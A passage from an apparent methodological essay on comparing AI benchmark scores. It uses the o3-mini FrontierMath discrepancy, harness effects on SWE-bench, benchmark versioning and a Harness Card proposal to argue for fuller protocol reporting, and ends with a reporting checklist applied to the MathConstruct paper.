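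Many score differences are too small to rank models reliably under any protocol. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, reanalysed a public comparison and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models weren't significant after correction for multiple tests. If two such models swap places after a protocol change, the swap may be due to chance.

It helps to test how much the gap between two models changed, as well as the gap itself. Suppose reprompts raise Model A from 56% to 65% on 200 problems and Model B from 60% to 61%. B leads by 4 points without reprompts, and A leads by 4 points with them. If the models disagree on 40 problems each time, split 24 to 16, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.27 for either lead. But A gained 18 problems and B gained 2, so the gap moved by 8 points, with an interval of about ±4 if the 20 gains were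 all on different problems. The reprompts clearly helped A more than B, even though neither comparison shows which model is better.

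## Reporting the protocol so that scores can be compared

When OpenAI (2025) released its small reasoning model o3-mini on 31 January 2025, it announced that the model solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt with high reasoning effort and a Python tool. Epoch AI tested o3-mini at the same effort in its own harness, which also lets models run Python, and got 11%. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, gave that figure in a blog comment and pointed readers to Epoch's public results page.

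OpenAI's announcement also contained lower scores. Its chart showed results without tools, and Glazer put the lower of the two headline figures at 10% or less. He was commenting on the blog post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, which also gives a score for eight tries.

| Who ran the test | Setting | o3-mini (high) on FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No tools | 10% or less |
| OpenAI | Eight tries | 20% |
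| OpenAI | Python tool, first attempt | Over 32% |
| Epoch AI | Python tool, Epoch's harness | 11% |

The same thing happened with the larger model o3. OpenAI claimed more than 25% in December 2024, and Epoch measured about 10% the following April, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. Gemini 3 Pro has since surpassed these scores, reaching 38% under Epoch's protocol in late 2025. But anyone who compared OpenAI's 32% with Epoch's score for another model would have been comparing two protocols as well as two models.

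### Why outsiders couldn't explain the gap

Epoch AI, which had no part in OpenAI's tests, suggested that the difference could be due to OpenAI using a more powerful internal harness, giving the model more computing time, or testing it on different problems. OpenAI's results came from a November 2024 version of the benchmark with 180 problems, while Epoch used 290 problems from a February 2025 version. A mathematician who had written problems for the benchmark commented on the blog post that OpenAI had probably tested its best internal version of the model, while Epoch tested the public one.

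The choice of problems can't explain the whole gap unless Epoch had replaced many of the early problems. Over 32% of 180 problems is at least 58 solved, and 11% of 290 is about 32. If all 180 problems had stayed in the benchmark and OpenAI's setup had solved none of those added later, it would still have scored at least 58 out of 290, or 20%. Even if it had solved all ten of the problems that Epoch had since made public and excluded, leaving those out would only have lowered its score to 17%.

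Some evidence supports computing time as an explanation. Glazer, who had the reasoning traces from OpenAI's high-scoring run, said that they were extremely long and that the model often caught its own errors and backtracked. Epoch's token limit at the time was apparently 100,000, a tenth of the present one. The results by difficulty also differed. OpenAI reported over 28% on the hardest of the three tiers, only a little below its overall score, whereas Epoch found that o3-mini at medium effort did much better on the easiest tier than on the other two. A large token budget could explain OpenAI's pattern if it helped most on hard problems, but the early subset may also have had an easier hardest tier.

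Nobody outside OpenAI could test these explanations. The announcement didn't describe the harness or give a token budget, and it presented the numbers as provisional. Epoch AI said of the discrepancy, "We lack full insight into their methods." The problems were also private. OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had exclusive access to part of it. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch admitted that it hadn't communicated this relationship clearly enough. Glazer was fairly sure that no publicly accessible setup could reach the higher score.

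In the same announcement, OpenAI gave more detail about SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that tests whether models can fix real software bugs. On 477 of its problems, o3-mini at high effort scored 39% with the open-source harness Agentless and 61% with an internal harness meant to get the most out of the model. Readers can see that the model scored 22 points higher with the internal harness, and they can rerun the Agentless evaluation themselves. A similar pair of scores for FrontierMath, one from a public harness and one from OpenAI's own, would have resolved most of the questions about the 32%.

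### When the benchmark changes

Two scores aren't comparable if the problems changed in between, even if the protocol is fully documented. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4, the hardest set. That left 338 of the original 350 problems, 12 of which are public. The o3-mini scores of 32% and 11% predate these corrections.

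An old score can be corrected by regrading the saved answers if the fault was in the grader. If the problem statement was wrong, the models answered the wrong question and have to be run again. Epoch did both in January 2026 after finding faults in two Tier 4 problems. It regraded the saved answers to the problem with the faulty grader, and five GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 configurations each gained a problem. For the problem with the faulty statement, Epoch reran every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and two of them solved the corrected version. Tier 4 had 48 private problems, so each was worth about 2 percentage points.

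Epoch changed its version number after these repairs. It also does so when it changes a limit or updates the evaluation software, so readers need the changelog to know what a new number means. Version 1.1.0, for instance, kept the same problems but gave models ten times as many tokens. Epoch then reran only a selection of recent, high-performing models, so the other models' scores presumably still reflected the smaller budget. Evaluators can avoid this ambiguity by versioning the problems, the scorer and the rest of the protocol separately, and by marking any score that predates a change.

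### One protocol for all models, or the best one for each

Evaluators disagree about which of o3-mini's two scores should go in a ranking, even if OpenAI's harness really did produce a score three times as high as Epoch's.

The argument for a single fixed protocol is that any difference in scores then comes from the models, or at least from how they respond to the same conditions. In an essay on why benchmarking is hard, Epoch AI warns that customising the harness for each model makes direct comparisons difficult and risks tuning the setup to the test to raise the score. Epoch considers a standard harness usually good enough for comparing models. It thinks evaluators need leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best current systems can do, even though these make results harder to reproduce.

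A fixed protocol can still favour some models. MiniMax reported that its model's score on τ-bench, the customer-service test, differed by 23 points depending on whether the harness used MiniMax's own programming interface or the standard one that most services support. OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer interface. An evaluator who sends every request through the standard interface treats all models identically, but this lowers the MiniMax model's score much more than it lowers the scores of OpenAI's models.

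The MathArena team's preference for unbiased metrics over merely accurate ones is useful for comparing models. Noise that favours no model brings the scores closer together, but the evaluator can compensate with more samples, which wouldn't correct a bias against a particular model. Accuracy matters more for a claim about a single model, such as "this model solves a third of FrontierMath."

By that standard, identical treatment isn't enough. Requiring every model to box its answer on the first try would have badly hurt Gemini 2.5 Pro's score but not those of most other models. MathArena's *Beyond Benchmarks* protocol is a compromise. It uses each developer's recommended sampling settings and the largest output the service allows, so those differ between models, but it gives every model the same help, including the format reprompt.

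Protocol choice matters much less on simple tests. Epoch found that four popular code libraries run GPQA-Diamond, the multiple-choice science test, with different prompts and default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. When Epoch varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, not a significant difference on 198 questions. Repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much. On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, switching the harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

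Zhang and colleagues argue against comparing agents without disclosing the harness. They ran three models in each of three harnesses on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The minimal harness had few aids. The improved one also compressed the context and gave clearer tool error messages, and the full one added checks of the model's work and the ability to return to an earlier state. The scores are percentages averaged over two runs.

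| Harness | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 52.5 | **55.0** | 52.0 |
| Improved | 56.5 | 58.5 | **59.0** |
| Full | **65.5** | 63.5 | 60.5 |

Each model came first in one harness, but the leads of 0.5 to 2.5 points on 100 tasks could easily be chance, and the researchers had deliberately picked three models with nearly equal scores. The harness effect is more convincing, because moving from the minimal to the full harness added 8.5 points for two of the models and 13 for GLM-5.1. The tasks were long coding jobs, so these figures don't predict how a format reprompt or a few rounds of code feedback would affect a mathematics ranking.

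Zhang and colleagues accept two kinds of comparison as valid. In a locked-harness protocol, every model runs in one specified harness. In a factorial protocol, the evaluator runs at least two models in at least two harnesses, then reports how much of the variation in scores comes from the model, how much comes from the harness, and how often the ranking changes. The factorial protocol can be affordable, since they put the cost of their nine combinations of model and harness at about $216.

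A sensible default for a mathematics ranking is to fix the rules about help (retries, tools, rounds and feedback) and use the settings each model's developer recommends. A developer's best result with its own harness is also worth publishing, but in a separate column, because it measures something different. Mixing the two kinds of score in one ranking leads readers to compare 32% with 11%.

### Reproducing developers' scores

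The o3-mini case might suggest that developers' scores are usually inflated. Epoch AI checked this on GPQA-Diamond, comparing published scores with its own for eight leading models, one per developer. None of the differences was statistically significant. GPT-5's published score was 85.7% and Epoch's was 84.5%. The largest gap was for Llama 4 Maverick, at 69.8% against 67%. Seven of the published scores came from the developers, and these averaged about 1 point above Epoch's. (The eighth, for Mistral Large, came from an outside evaluator whose result the company endorsed, and it was lower than Epoch's.)

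This is good evidence against large, systematic exaggeration on that test. It can't rule out small differences, because Epoch's standard errors were 2 to 3 points, so only a gap of roughly 4 to 6 points or more would have been significant. Scores are also easy to match on GPQA-Diamond, because each question has four options and the standard setup has no tools or code rounds, which leaves few ways for the protocol to affect the score. A match there is weak evidence that scores would match on FrontierMath, where the model can run programs until its budget runs out.

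In an older mismatch on the same test, Anthropic claimed 65% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI got 55 ± 3% over 16 runs. Epoch believes the evaluation settings differed, but says the exact cause is hard to find because evaluators often don't report the prompt and temperature.

Trying to reproduce a developer's score can also expose the evaluator's own mistakes. The MathArena team couldn't match OpenAI's scores for its open gpt-oss models because the companies hosting them used early software that ignored the requested reasoning effort and always set it to medium. The team then ran the model on its own machines. It also removed "think step by step" from its prompts after its score for Gemini 3 Flash differed from Google's. Without the published scores, the team could have blamed the models for both errors.

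### What the disclosure proposals ask for

Zhang and colleagues want every submission to an agent benchmark to include a "Harness Card", a structured description of the harness under seven headings: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability, verification and governance. They aim to make differences between harnesses visible while leaving evaluators free to choose their own.

For retries, the card has entries for the retry policy, the stopping rule, the kinds of error that trigger a retry, and any rule for returning to an earlier state. For tools, it has entries for the full list, how the harness describes them to the model, the format of error messages, and whether each tool is visible to the model. Time limits, the maximum number of steps and network access go under execution, and the answer parser goes under verification.

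That covers most of what a reader would have needed to interpret OpenAI's 32%. A mathematics evaluation also needs fields for the wording of a format reprompt, whether the model may solve the problem again, and whether an unreadable answer counts as wrong. The card lacks these fields. It also has none for the number of runs or the cost, though the paper reports both for its own experiment.

The paper's own harnesses show why short entries can mislead. The main text describes the minimal harness as having no retry logic, but the detailed specification allows one retry after malformed output. The full harness lists malformed output as a retryable error alongside timeouts and rate limits. These may all be routine interruptions in a coding agent, but a report on a mathematics test needs separate entries for infrastructure retries and format reprompts.

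Disclosure also leaves developers in charge of testing their own models. Developers could instead give an outside auditor access to each model before release. The auditor could test every model with one standard setup and, if a developer asks, run a second test with that developer's tools, then publish both scores. This would have prevented the confusion over o3-mini, but the auditor would then make the detailed decisions and would still have to write down the retry rules.

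Publishing the code and the logs is the most complete disclosure. For the tests it runs itself, Epoch publishes code extremely close to what it used. For most of these tests, readers can also open a log of every exchange with the model and see how the harness scored each answer. To keep FrontierMath's private problems secret, Epoch shows logs only for the public ones, but it still discloses the protocol, including the full prompt, the limits and the version numbers of the Python libraries.

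Some results can be misleading without this information. Three old models in Epoch's results scored 13% to 15% on GPQA-Diamond, where random guessing would give 25%. Epoch explains that it gives no points for an answer in the wrong format. A reader who didn't know that rule might conclude that the models were worse than chance at science.

### A reporting checklist

The checklist below adds the math-specific fields that the usual description of the model and harness omits. The last column fills in the checklist for the earlier 200-problem ablation example, using invented settings and costs.

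| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, reasoning effort, sampling settings and host | Model A, high effort, developer's defaults and service |
| Problems | Dataset version and any subset | Version 1.2, all 200 problems |
| Retry trigger | What causes a reprompt, and whether any message depends on the grade | No readable answer, and no message depends on the grade |
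| Retry message | The full text, with every possible error | Printed in an appendix |
| Maximum rounds | Format reprompts and code rounds, counted separately | 1 reprompt, no code rounds |
| Re-solving | Whether a retry may contain new mathematics, and how the harness prevents it | Forbidden: thinking off, 300-token limit |
| Tools and limits | Tools, time, memory, network access and tokens, and what happens at each limit | No tools, 64,000 tokens for the first response, then the reprompt |
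| Scorer | Version of the parser, checker and any model judge | Parser 2.3, no judge |
| Unreadable answers | How they count, and their share before and after retries | Wrong: 20% before, 0% after |
| Infrastructure retries | Which failures, how many retries, and what happens if they all fail | Same request resent until it succeeds, 7 problems affected |
| Runs | Number per problem, and the interval | 1 run, ±6.6 points |
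| Cost | Per problem, with retries shown separately | $0.21, of which $0.01 for reprompts |
| Scores | First-response and final accuracy | 56% first, 65% final |

The two scores on the last line should appear together wherever the result does, including on a leaderboard. Most readers will never open an appendix, but they can see from "65% (56% on first responses)" that retries mattered. For a test with code rounds, the first-response score may be meaningless because the model may use its first response to write a program rather than to answer. It is better in that case to report the score from a separate run without code alongside the main result.

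The "exact version" in the first line should be a dated model name where the developer supplies one. The line should also include whether the public can use that version, which is still unclear for o3-mini.

OpenAI's FrontierMath sentence fills in only the lines for reasoning effort, the Python tool and first-attempt scoring. Epoch later supplied the number of problems. The lines for maximum rounds, tokens and cost are blank, so readers can't use those figures to test the computing-time explanation.

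### MathConstruct against the checklist

MathConstruct is a fair test of the checklist because it reports retries more openly than most papers do. The next table applies the checklist to the paper's main results, which don't involve code.

| Item | What the paper states | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Model names, temperature 1, top-p 0.9 and the services used | o3-mini's reasoning effort |
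| Problems | 121 problems, 455 variations, and a dated note on corrections | Which problems changed |
| Retry trigger | No boxed answer, or a parser error | Nothing |
| Retry message | The full template and three error messages | Whether there are other error messages |
| Maximum rounds | Two reprompts | Nothing |
| Re-solving | Examples of models trying again after feedback | **Any rule on whether they may** |
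| Tools and limits | 16,000 tokens, 32,000 for the o1 family, no limit for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Which limit applied to o3-mini |
| Scorer | The parsing rules, one checker in full, and a link to the code | A version number |
| Unreadable answers | A separate error category, charted for o3-mini and QwQ | An explicit scoring rule, and the share for the other 12 models |
| Infrastructure retries | Nothing | **Everything** |
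| Runs | Nothing | **The number of runs, and intervals for the main scores** |
| Cost | Total per model, such as $68.92 for o3-mini and $415.33 for o1 | The share spent on reprompts |
| Scores | Final accuracy for all 14 models | **First-response accuracy, apart from o3-mini's 15-point gain** |

Balunović and colleagues describe the retry trigger, the message and the two-reprompt limit well enough for another team to copy them exactly. Papers most often omit these details. The public code may supply some of the information that is still missing.

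The paper doesn't report o3-mini's reasoning effort, which matters because the project's two released scores for the model are about 14 points apart. The paper's 60.5% is close to the score labelled "high", so high effort is a reasonable guess. The token limit is harder to guess because it depends on whether o3-mini counts as part of the "o1 family". If it doesn't, o3-mini beat o1 with half the token limit per response.

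The missing runs and first-response scores affect how much of the ranking a reader can trust. For o3-mini, a 95% interval would be about ±4.5 points if all 455 variations were independent and ±8.7 if the variations of each problem always succeeded or failed together. Under either assumption, its 15.6-point lead over o1 is too large to attribute to sampling error, though it may not hold under a different protocol. Five models scored between 4.1% and 5.0%, and these differences are too small to rank them.

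Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 28.8% and o1-mini scored 26.9%. Flash Thinking had no token limit, whereas o1-mini was limited to 32,000 tokens, and the paper doesn't show how much either model gained from reprompts. The 1.9-point lead could come from better mathematical ability, the token limit, the reprompts or chance.

The MathConstruct team could calculate first-response accuracy and the share of unreadable answers for all 14 models if it kept the responses. But failed requests often can't be counted after a run, because many harnesses resend them without logging the failure. Evaluators should fill in the checklist before the run and make sure the harness logs every item on it.
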